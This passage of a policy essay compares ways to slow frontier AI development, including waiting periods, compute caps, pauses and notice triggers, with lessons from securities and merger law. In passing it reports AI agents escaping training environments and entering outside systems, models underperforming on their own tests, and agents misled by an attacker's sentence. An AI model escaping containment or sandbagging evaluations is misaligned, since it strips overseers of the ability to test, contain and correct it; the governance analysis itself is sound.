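labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total, with labour unchanged, would slow software progress to about 52% of its former speed. The slowdown could be larger because AI agents that do research also use compute, which the cap would limit.

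If a cap halved the speed of all work in the earlier example, E would arrive on day 450 instead of day 225. That is three times as long as the delay from a 60-day wait. With both measures, E would arrive on day 540. The combined delay of 315 days is slightly more than the sum of the two separate delays, because the company no longer finishes a model before the previous one's wait is over.

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, elifland and romeo (2026) had already compared the two approaches in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a lag, a company may do AI research only with models that have reached a certain age, or with models no more capable than those it had that long ago. They also consider a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research. They judge caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally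 they would combine a cap with one of the other two, because the cap slows development immediately and the other measure has more of its effect later. They consider the choice close enough that whichever is politically easier should come first.

Enforcing a cap requires knowing how a company uses its computers. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, the company would log every job, sort capabilities research from other work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Sorting is difficult because some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which closes an obvious loophole but also limits some safety research.

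A company could cheat by misclassifying jobs or using computers not covered by the accounts. In a longer version of the same proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that further checks could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to evade them. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%.

A waiting period has much the same enforcement problem. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could use a forbidden model on unmonitored computers. An inspector who saw only the official research logs would miss it. The accounts needed for a cap would therefore help to enforce a waiting period too.

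*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that capabilities research needs to be cut. In its economic model, a regulator can get more computing power for safety research by taking it from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from customers, and using much of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

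This is a reasonable argument for spending more on safety whatever else happens. But Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a slowdown of many years would achieve. The remaining risk is also very high, and people who think the initial chance of catastrophe is 75% are unlikely to be satisfied with reducing it to 51%.

### Limits that depend on safeguards

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different one. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's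 *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they do not mean the limits to be permanent.

Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would stay in place until the company showed adequate safeguards, however long that took. If a regulator decided whether the safeguards were adequate, the company would need a licence for each step up in capability.

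OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is fairly easy to compute, but it may miss abilities that a model gains after pretraining, such as GLM-5.3's improved hacking, because training a model to attack software doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text.

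Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not specify where to set it, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that did not. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that the company will stop for a specific failure, but an agreement would also have to hold when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

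Deciding what counts as adequate proof may be harder than choosing a measure. METR and Anthropic disagreed even when METR had extensive access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

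Amodei also favours limits tied to safety. Lifland opposes relying on them for now, because risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgments. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. A fixed wait or a cap requires fewer such judgments, though people still have to decide which models and research it covers.

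### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would rather begin with a pause. Lifland recommends stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China by other means. The project's long-term plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

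The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano wants development to stop until alignment and security are in a much better state. If Christiano's timing is right, a 60-day wait would affect a few models at most before AI could take over.

Others propose that a single company pause first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a conditional pause, in which the company stops capabilities research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if nobody follows. This limits how far it could fall behind. But Irving acknowledges that a conditional promise is not necessarily easier to obtain than an ordinary one. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and companies rarely act on such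 evidence.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a "blunder" if companies later have to resume from a worse position. Part of the danger is that chips keep accumulating during the pause. Ronbodkin models computing power as growing by about 180% a year, so a company that paused for a year might resume with 2.8 times as much. Its research would then be nearly 60% faster under Greenblatt's formula. In the earlier example, the four successors would take about 142 days instead of 225, and the company would recover 83 of the 365 days it had lost. Most of the delay would remain, but the models would arrive in quicker succession, which people who want to slow development hope to avoid. A deal that also limited new chips would reduce this problem.

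In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Like Lifland's plan, the bill combines a domestic pause with diplomacy, since it also directs the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety.

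R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects to the pause's uncertain length and to the power that the new department would have over technology and speech. It also cites a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2032, much of which a long pause would presumably put at risk. R Street opposes most government control of AI, so its opposition is expected, but its objection to the uncertain length is strong, because an open-ended pause is even harder to plan around than an unpredictable review unless the law specifies what would end it.

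### Using several measures in turn

Leicht divides the options into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and speed limits that cap how much progress is allowed at a time. A waiting period is closest to a speed limit. He thinks input limits are fairly easy to game and doubts any of the three would work well enough alone, so he recommends using them in sequence.

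Leicht argues that many people who oppose safety regulation could support this, because slower progress gives institutions and cyber defenders time to adapt and makes harsher intervention less likely. He expects American politicians to lose patience with rapid AI progress even without an agreement with China. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, politicians may shut down a company or two, or ban new models. The export controls on Fable and Mythos in June make such a reaction plausible.

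A waiting period could be ready sooner than most of the alternatives. Anthropic is already trying one, while OpenAI's limits have no starting point and the computing accounts needed for a cap still have to be built and tested. Lifland sees both the practice and the weeks of delay as benefits of the 14-day experiment. Others will learn more from it if Anthropic publishes how often its staff asked for exceptions, which work it allowed as safety research, and whether anyone used a new model too early.

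## Which step should start the clock

Amodei's waiting period would start when a company finishes training a model, whereas the 21 days in the Secure AI Act would start only when the company wants to sell it. These moments can be months apart. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published charts on 4 December that include unreleased internal models from August, September and November. A 90-day wait that started when the August model was completed would have ended by late November, while one that depended on a public release would not have begun.

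If the waiting period starts before the model exists, outsiders can still prevent a great deal but have little to examine. Starting it just before the developer publishes the weights lets them examine everything, but by then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor.

### Notice without a wait

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the legal test for "systemic risk", or once the developer knows that it will. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model meets the test if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it has them. The Act presumes these capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Companies plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the notice may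 be due during training. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the European market. The Commission can later make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer does not have to wait while the Commission decides.

The United States briefly had an earlier trigger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report planned and current training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which at full capacity could complete such a run in under 12 days. The order did not require companies to get approval or wait, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

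California also came close to regulating the start of training. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, but its successor, SB 53, does not, according to the law firm ZwillGen. As described in the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a transparency report "at or before" the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time. The bill sets no standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer only has to explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

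New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, follow the same pattern of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with notice, but a notice that arrives on the day of release gives its readers no time to respond beforehand.

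| Step | Existing duty to give notice | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | US order of 2023 (revoked): report planned and current runs | None |
| During training | EU AI Act: notify the Commission within two weeks | None |
| Internal use | California: summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | None |
| Use for AI research | None of its own | None |
| Public release | California: transparency report at or before release; EU code: model report by release | None |
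| Deployment as an agent | None apart from those for the model | None |
| Open-weight release | As for public release | None |
| After a serious incident | California: in many cases 15 days; New York: 72 hours | Too late for one |

### Before training starts

A developer that has not yet started training can describe the size of the run, the capabilities it expects, its plans for testing and how it will protect the weights. The description of how it will protect the weights may be the most useful, because an inspector can check it at once. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is likely to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff.

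An outsider who objects at this point could prevent every later harm, including theft of the weights. But testers can't find flaws yet because the model doesn't exist. Their daily rate of discovery in the earlier formula for the best length of wait would be close to zero, and so would the value of waiting for them. A week or two to inspect security makes more sense than 60 days.

A developer could avoid the trigger by planning a run just below the threshold and extending it later. California's law is meant to prevent this. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But intentions are hard to prove, and a company can honestly change its mind when a run goes well. A simpler rule would require a new notice whenever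 a run is about to exceed its declared size.

### The trouble with counting operations

Regulators chose computing power because they could know it in advance. It was also a fairly good guide to capability, since larger runs predictably produced better models.

Training compute has become a worse guide to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California does not count a model below that threshold as a frontier model, however capable it is, so its release requires no transparency report. Some of these models may still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

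The American threshold still has some use despite Kaplan's statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses others that rivals would have called frontier models a few months earlier. The figure apparently includes the training that follows pretraining, so counting that stage more carefully would not bring the missed models under the rule.

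Caputo foresaw that compute thresholds would weaken, but partly for a different reason. In 2025 there were reports that pretraining had stopped producing much better models, and he expected companies to turn to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining has kept improving, as charts from Anthropic and OpenAI show. But better algorithms still weaken a fixed threshold, because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two thirds each year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, barely above the European threshold.

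Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would bring in more companies whose models are far from the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition burdens relatively benign models. For example, a company might have to give notice before training a large but unremarkable model for weather forecasts or translation, and that notice would be of little use.

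### What could replace compute

California has to face this question by 1 January 2027, the deadline for its technology department to recommend whether to change the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are a reasonable test for the alternatives.

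| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly | Partly, from chips and electricity | Misses efficient models |
| Company's yearly spending on training | Yes | Fairly | Yes, through audited accounts | Does not show which model is dangerous |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by forecast | Only with an agreed test text | With access to the model | Misses gains from later training |
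| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | No | With access to the model | Results come after training |

OpenAI favours pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, as the measure for its proposed limits. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It would be less troublesome as a trigger for notice, because a wrong reading would only cause an unnecessary notice or a late one.

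Spending works better for deciding which companies a rule covers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's $500 million revenue threshold for its strictest duties, the spending threshold can cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue. The $100 million threshold is also low. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is over $100 million a day, though not all of it is for training.

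However, ARI requires a company to pass both thresholds. A developer that kept every run below 10^26 would never be covered, even if it spent billions. Kaplan's figures show that it could still build very good models. Covering companies that pass either threshold would close this gap, with the spending threshold raised to perhaps $1 billion to avoid covering too many ordinary firms. ARI expects regulators to revise the compute threshold and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

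The most workable arrangement is probably to use spending or compute to decide which companies must give notice, and tests of the finished model to decide whether a waiting period applies. Then nobody has to predict a model's abilities before training. But a developer has some influence over its own tests, and a model may perform below its actual ability in them, so the agency would need to run some of the tests itself.

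### Many small updates

Software companies rarely release one large new product a year, and the same may soon be true of AI developers. California's phrase "substantially modified" leaves room for argument about how much change counts as substantial. Comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period, as suggested earlier, also affects how many reviews the agency has to do.

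Suppose a company must wait again whenever its model gains 10 points on some index of dangerous abilities, and it improves the model by one point a week. No update would trigger a wait if each were compared with the previous week's version, but every tenth update would if the comparison were with the last model reviewed. The second method would require about five reviews a year, and with 60-day waits the company would have a model under review most of the time. Five such companies would send the agency 26 models a year, with about four waiting at any moment. A regulator needs to know this workload before choosing the number of points, because a smaller number could overwhelm its testers.

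Some updates should not wait. If a developer finds that its model helps people attack hospitals, a rule that delays the repair by 60 days does harm. The developer could install such a repair at once and report it afterwards, with results from a fixed set of automated tests to show that the update did not also make the model more capable.

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. If the developer gives it better tools or more time to reason, it may complete tasks it failed before. A rule that applies only to new weights would not cover these gains, so the tests should use the strongest set-up the developer intends to offer.

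### First use inside the company

ARI counts internal use as deployment because, it argues, models can become dangerously capable inside a company before any are released to the public. California's definition counts only access by third parties. The state's law does require the largest developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a company can use a model for most of that time before the state learns of it.

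Starting the clock at public release also gives companies an incentive to keep models in-house, where the rule never applies. A company can keep using a model privately even if it thinks the model is too dangerous to sell, so the most worrying models may be the ones that stay in-house longest.

The incidents disclosed between July and September 2026, in which models under test entered real outside systems, show that internal use alone can directly harm outsiders. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of such cases. A notice given before release would not have helped the organisations affected.

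A wait before internal use would not necessarily have helped them either, since testing is what people are supposed to do during a wait. Preventing this kind of accident depends on whether the test environment is really closed off. Before testing a model that has tools for attacking computers, the developer should have to describe how the environment is contained and ideally let someone inspect it. This could take days and need not delay less dangerous tests.

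A notice of first internal use could also include the company's early test results, which staff and systems will have access, and how the company will monitor them. At this point an outsider could still prevent damage to the company's own systems and stop the model from contributing to the next one. But a developer could avoid this trigger, because it decides when training is "finished" and could keep a model officially in training while staff use unfinished versions. A better trigger would be the first time anyone uses any version for a purpose other than training or testing it.

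On 18 November California's government published recommendations that would cover more of this period, though they are not law. They include independent testing during training, development and deployment, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) also think California will have to respond to self-improvement, but they describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence first. They worry that hasty rules could entrench bad policy. A notice with a short wait seems a fair compromise, because it produces evidence and is easy to lengthen or repeal.

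### Use for AI research

Using a model internally for AI research needs separate treatment because the effects on the next model remain after the company switches the old one off.

It is hard to say when this kind of use begins. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that today's systems show early signs of recursive self-improvement, since AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers agree but others see only ordinary tools in work that people direct. If a trigger depended on "recursive self-improvement", this disagreement would end up in court. Amodei's rule, explained earlier, mostly avoids the problem because it uses a model's age instead.

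Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would instead require companies to disclose how AI helps them develop new models (DiMolfetta, October 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's August blueprint models these disclosures on the reports that listed companies send to financial regulators. Each developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research.

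The filings would rely on quantities that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power spent on autonomous AI work and the share of that work a person examines. A company would also have to report whether its reviewers can intervene before the AI's output enters other research, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for them to assess it. A regulator would learn much more from these disclosures than from a statement that humans remain in charge. For example, if 40% of the research computing ran autonomously and people checked 2% of the results, the regulator could ask the company why it checked so few.

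The filings would be confidential except for public summaries on safety and oversight, and the government would publish industry totals each year. No company would be punished for a truthful disclosure alone, which would remove one reason to hide bad news.

The disclosure does not itself delay anything, because the four days begin only after a change has happened. By then, the new model may have been doing research for more than four days. In the last section's invented example, three new generations arrive within 45 days, so one quarterly report could cover all of them.

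ARI does propose ways to stop a developer. In an emergency, officials could halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Companies would also have to state in their safety frameworks when they will stop, and development or deployment should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI sets no time limit on that halt, so it could last longer than any fixed wait. The emergency power has a different weakness, since officials can use it only after learning of the danger.

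A waiting period would fit well with these disclosures. A company could be required to file them before it gives a significantly better model a larger share of its research, and the wait could start at the filing. The company could still evade the rule by having the new model write training data or plans that an older model then uses. The rule would therefore have to cover the new model's output as well as the model, and auditors would need to trace where the output went.

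### Public release and agents

A notice given at public launch can be complete, with final test results, the safeguards that users will meet and the customers who will get access first. Outsiders can still prevent misuse by the public and give defenders time to prepare, but they are too late to affect most internal use. Existing duties are concentrated at this step, and the voluntary federal review also takes place here. A public launch is the easiest trigger to see, although a developer could postpone it by calling an early release an evaluation, since California does not count access given mainly to evaluate the model.

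Agents fit this scheme badly. Caputo noticed that the EU AI Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from the systems people build with them. A customer often connects a model to a company's email or bank account months after the model's release. A waiting period that starts when the developer launches the model has ended by then, and starting a new one for every customer would be unreasonable.

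An agent is easy to switch off, but some of its actions are permanent. A developer or customer can therefore give it access in steps. At first it might only read files and draft actions, and later it might make changes that a backup can undo. It would take irreversible actions without asking only after it had built a good record.

Arithmetic helps show why this often works better than a wait. If testers watch an agent complete n independent tasks without a serious error, they can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tasks, the rate could still be one in 1,000. If the agent then does 100,000 tasks a day for customers, it could make 100 serious errors a day. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, the testers need 300,000 clean tasks, which takes 30 days at 10,000 a day.

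So a gradual approach can take as long as a waiting period, but customers benefit from the agent's work in the meantime, and the evidence comes from real tasks. Suppose 2% of those 10,000 daily tasks involve something irreversible and a person spends a minute approving each one. That is 200 minutes of work a day, which most businesses can staff. But the person may start approving everything without reading it.

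The calculation assumes that the tasks resemble each other and that errors are unrelated. An attacker who finds a sentence that misleads the agent can use it against thousands of copies on the same day, even if those copies have a good record. This is a reason to limit the number of copies as well as what each one may do.

Granting permissions in steps also works only if the agent stays within them. The models that entered outside systems during tests went further than their testers intended, and a rule about which stage a model is in will not confine one that can break through a barrier. Widening permissions gradually is probably enough for an ordinary office agent, but an agent with strong hacking abilities should have a waiting period before it first connects to an open network, so that outsiders can test the barrier itself.

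A notice for an agent could list its tools, the actions it may take without approval, and who can cut off its access. Whoever grants the access is best placed to write the notice. Requiring one for every AI office assistant would overwhelm the agency with paperwork, so the duty should apply to very large deployments and to deployments in systems such as power grids and hospitals. A company might avoid the duty by splitting one large deployment among several subsidiaries, but a rule can prevent this by counting the subsidiaries' deployments together.

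### Open weights

Publishing weights is the easiest step to define, because outsiders either can download the file or can't. The notice should come with the exact file the developer means to publish and its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Testers can then confirm that the published model is the one they examined. They should also test versions with the safeguards removed by further training, since anyone who downloads the model can make those.

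At this stage outsiders can prevent only the consequences of publishing the weights, which nobody can prevent afterwards. A developer might avoid starting the clock by giving the weights to a very large group of "research partners", by publishing through a company abroad, or by letting a copy leak. The rule should therefore cover any transfer of weights to people the developer does not control, and treat poor security as a breach when a leak follows.

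Most users could still use the model during the wait. The developer can offer it through its own servers while the testers work, and withdraw it if the testers find something serious. People who need to run it on their own computers, for privacy or research, would have to wait until the testers finish.

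## What waiting periods in securities and merger law achieved

Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to describe its business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, and then wait. Companies have had to do this since the 1930s, and since 1978 they have also had to give notice and wait before most large mergers. Under both laws, the company may go ahead if the government does nothing before the time runs out. Most companies selling shares for the first time still wait until the SEC is satisfied, however long that takes, while about 98% of reported mergers face no formal extension beyond the first month.

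### How a share sale works

A company first files a registration statement, a long document about its business, finances and risks. Under section 8 of the Securities Act of 1933, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and the company may not sell the securities until then. If the company amends the statement before then without the SEC's consent, the 20 days start again.

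Congress meant this waiting period largely for buyers. In its report on the 1933 bill, which proposed a 30-day wait, the House committee complained that banks sometimes sold a whole issue of shares within a day, so that small dealers had to commit themselves blindly. The SEC checks whether the company has told buyers what they need to know, but leaves buyers to decide whether the shares are a good investment.

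If a registration statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, the SEC has 10 days from filing to notify the company, and after a hearing it can refuse to let the statement take effect. If the SEC finds a false claim or an important omission at any later time, it can hold a hearing and issue a stop order, which suspends the registration. It can also demand the company's books and question people under oath, and it can issue a stop order if the company obstructs the examination.

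The SEC rarely has to go that far. Its staff read the filing and send written comments, usually after about four weeks, when the 20 days would already have passed. A company that let the statement take effect after 20 days would be selling shares while the regulator still had questions, and investors could sue over any errors. So companies normally add a "delaying amendment", a short passage that postpones the effective date until the SEC acts. They answer the comments, revise the document and then request "acceleration", asking the SEC to declare the statement effective on a date that suits the sale.

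Companies prefer explicit clearance to a regulator's silence, so a law that lets them proceed by default has come to work much like a permission system. AI developers might behave the same way under a waiting period if they feared lawsuits or sudden government intervention. OpenAI waited for the administration to approve GPT-5.6, though it had no known legal duty to.

The early history of the Act also shows that a registrant could end an examination by withdrawing. A man named Jones asked to withdraw his registration statement on the 19th day, one day before it would have taken effect. The SEC refused and continued with a stop-order hearing, but the Supreme Court sided with Jones in 1936. A federal appeals court later upheld the SEC's orders in a similar dispute, *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, because it found enough differences between the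 cases, including changes in the law. An AI law should settle in advance whether a developer can end an examination by withdrawing its notice. Jones's withdrawal at least meant that nobody would buy the shares, but a developer that withdrew a model from review could still use it internally.

### How the wait became looser

The 1933 Act barred offers as well as sales until the registration took effect. This made it hard for buyers to use the waiting period to study an offering, since nobody could legally offer them the shares. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to make offers as soon as they had filed, including through a preliminary prospectus, but kept the ban on sales. Letting a developer host its model, but not release the weights, while testers examine them would be a similar compromise.

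In 2005 the SEC went much further and let the largest companies file a registration that takes effect immediately, so that they can sell shares whenever market conditions are favorable. To qualify, a company generally needs $700 million of shares held by outside investors or $1 billion of recent debt, according to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Transformative Offering Reform*. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues explain in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that the SEC treated size and a history of regular reports as evidence that the public already knew the company well.

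In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting many smaller companies skip the waiting period too. About 74% of companies that file regular reports could then do so, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Broad Expansion of Shelf Registration Access and Capital Markets Efficiencies* (2026).

Established AI developers may ask for a similar fast track, but the reasoning behind it does not apply as well to them. Someone who buys new shares in a large company gets more of a business that analysts already follow. A new frontier model may do things its predecessor could not, and established developers are the most likely to build one. Even without a new pretraining run, Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on a hacking test in about two months. Automatic clearance would make more sense for a small update to a model that testers have already examined than for everything a trusted company makes.

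### The shutdown of autumn 2025

Much of the federal government closed for 43 days from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. The SEC sent home more than 90% of its staff and kept around 390 people, mostly for urgent enforcement and market monitoring (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody would review or accelerate registration statements. The largest companies could still use automatic registration (*Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Implications of Government Shutdown on Securities Transactions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Others could wait for the staff to return, or remove their delaying amendments and let their registration statements take effect after 20 days.

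MapLight, a Californian biotech company, chose to wait out the 20 days. It filed an amended statement with a fixed price on 6 October, and the registration took effect on 26 October. Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, thought MapLight was the first operating company to price its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) during the shutdown, and knew of none that had done so in the 2018–19 shutdown. Navan, a travel software company hoping for a valuation of $6.2 billion, followed on 30 October, according to Goswami (2025), in *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public*.

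Few companies took this route. IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* counted eight planned offerings that had dropped their delaying amendments, while companies of all kinds filed over 900 registration statements during the shutdown. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of filing, but they suggest that most companies preferred to wait for review to resume.

MapLight's prospectus helps explain why. In it, the company warned that the SEC might still issue a stop order, and that MapLight might have to correct the prospectus after the sale, which could lower the share price and lead to lawsuits. MapLight's decision was also less risky than it seems. It had made its filing public on 19 September, before the shutdown, and Ervine infers that the SEC staff probably had few comments left. The SEC also made the route easier in October by letting companies leave out the exact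 price, according to *Another First* (2025).

When SEC staff returned on 13 November, they confirmed that registration statements without a delaying amendment would still take effect after 20 days. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces their guidance, which adds that liability and fraud laws apply to these statements as to any other. Reviewers then had to work through a significant backlog, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). A partial shutdown began on 31 January 2026, and the SEC again warned that it could not accelerate registrations, according to Deloitte's *SEC Updates FAQs Related to U.S. Government Shutdown* (2026).

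The automatic clock kept the market open for companies willing to take a risk, while earlier review and the threat of lawsuits gave buyers some protection. A developer that gave notice of a new AI model on the first day of a shutdown would have had no earlier review unless it had volunteered for one. The Secure AI Act's 21-day wait would end before the staff returned for any notice filed in the first 22 days of a 43-day shutdown. A 60-day wait would leave the staff at least 17 days after their return.

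Congress could instead stop the clock whenever the agency is closed. But the start-up in the earlier example, which spends $2 million a day, would then lose $86 million over 43 days because of a budget dispute. Licensed private testers, whom Sexton suggests as an alternative to CAISI, could keep working through a shutdown. They would avoid both problems if the law let them recommend an extension to a judge.

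### Why Congress made merging companies wait

American law already banned mergers that seriously reduce competition, but before 1976 the government often had to challenge them after they had happened. In a speech on the first 20 years of merger notification, Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave El Paso Natural Gas as an example of how badly this worked. El Paso, the only supplier of gas to California, bought a company that wanted to compete with it there. The government sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay". El Paso took another ten years to do so, and it earned an estimated $10 million a year from the purchase for as long as it kept the company.

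El Paso was an extreme case, but other attempts to undo mergers also tended to fail. Kenneth Elzinga, an economist, studied the remedies the government had won and judged 90% of them unsuccessful or deficient. In three of the four cases he considered adequate, the government had stopped the merger before it happened. By the time a court ruled, the buyer had usually combined the two firms' staff, technology and brands, which made the firms very hard to separate. An AI model's contribution to its successor is just as hard to separate out.

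In 1969 the FTC set up its own programme for reporting mergers in advance, but it had no power to make companies wait while it investigated. Companies had little reason to supply information quickly or postpone the deal, so the agency often ran out of time to prepare a case. Baer calls this a major problem with the programme, which Congress replaced with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Laws that require notice without a wait, such as California's, may have the same problem.

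### From notice to second request

Under the 1976 Act, the buyer and the seller usually both file a form with the FTC and the Department of Justice, and then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. An agency that wants to know more must send a "second request" for documents and data before the period ends. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have largely complied (10 for cash offers). To stop the merger, the agency has to persuade a judge.

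Baer thinks companies cooperate because the last 30 days do not begin until they have handed over the information. A similar rule would be useful for AI. If a waiting period began only once testers had adequate access, Moonshot would have had a reason to host Kimi K3 in a way that allowed full testing.

The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest annual figures:

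| Stage, October 2024 to September 2025 | Mergers | Share of those open to a second request |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the agencies | 2,006 | |
| Open to a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Given to one agency for a first investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request sent | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported merger | 16 | 0.8% |

The agencies also acted against two mergers that companies either did not have to report or did not report. Of the 18 actions in total, five began as lawsuits to block the deal and five as negotiated settlements. In the other eight, the companies abandoned or restructured the merger. Some of these cases began with filings from an earlier year, so the share in the last row is approximate.

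Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early. The agencies agreed in 1,102 of 1,374 cases (80%) in fiscal year 2016, none of 780 in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025, although nothing in the statute had changed. If an AI law lets a regulator end a wait early, it should state when the regulator must do so.

### What it costs to jump the gun

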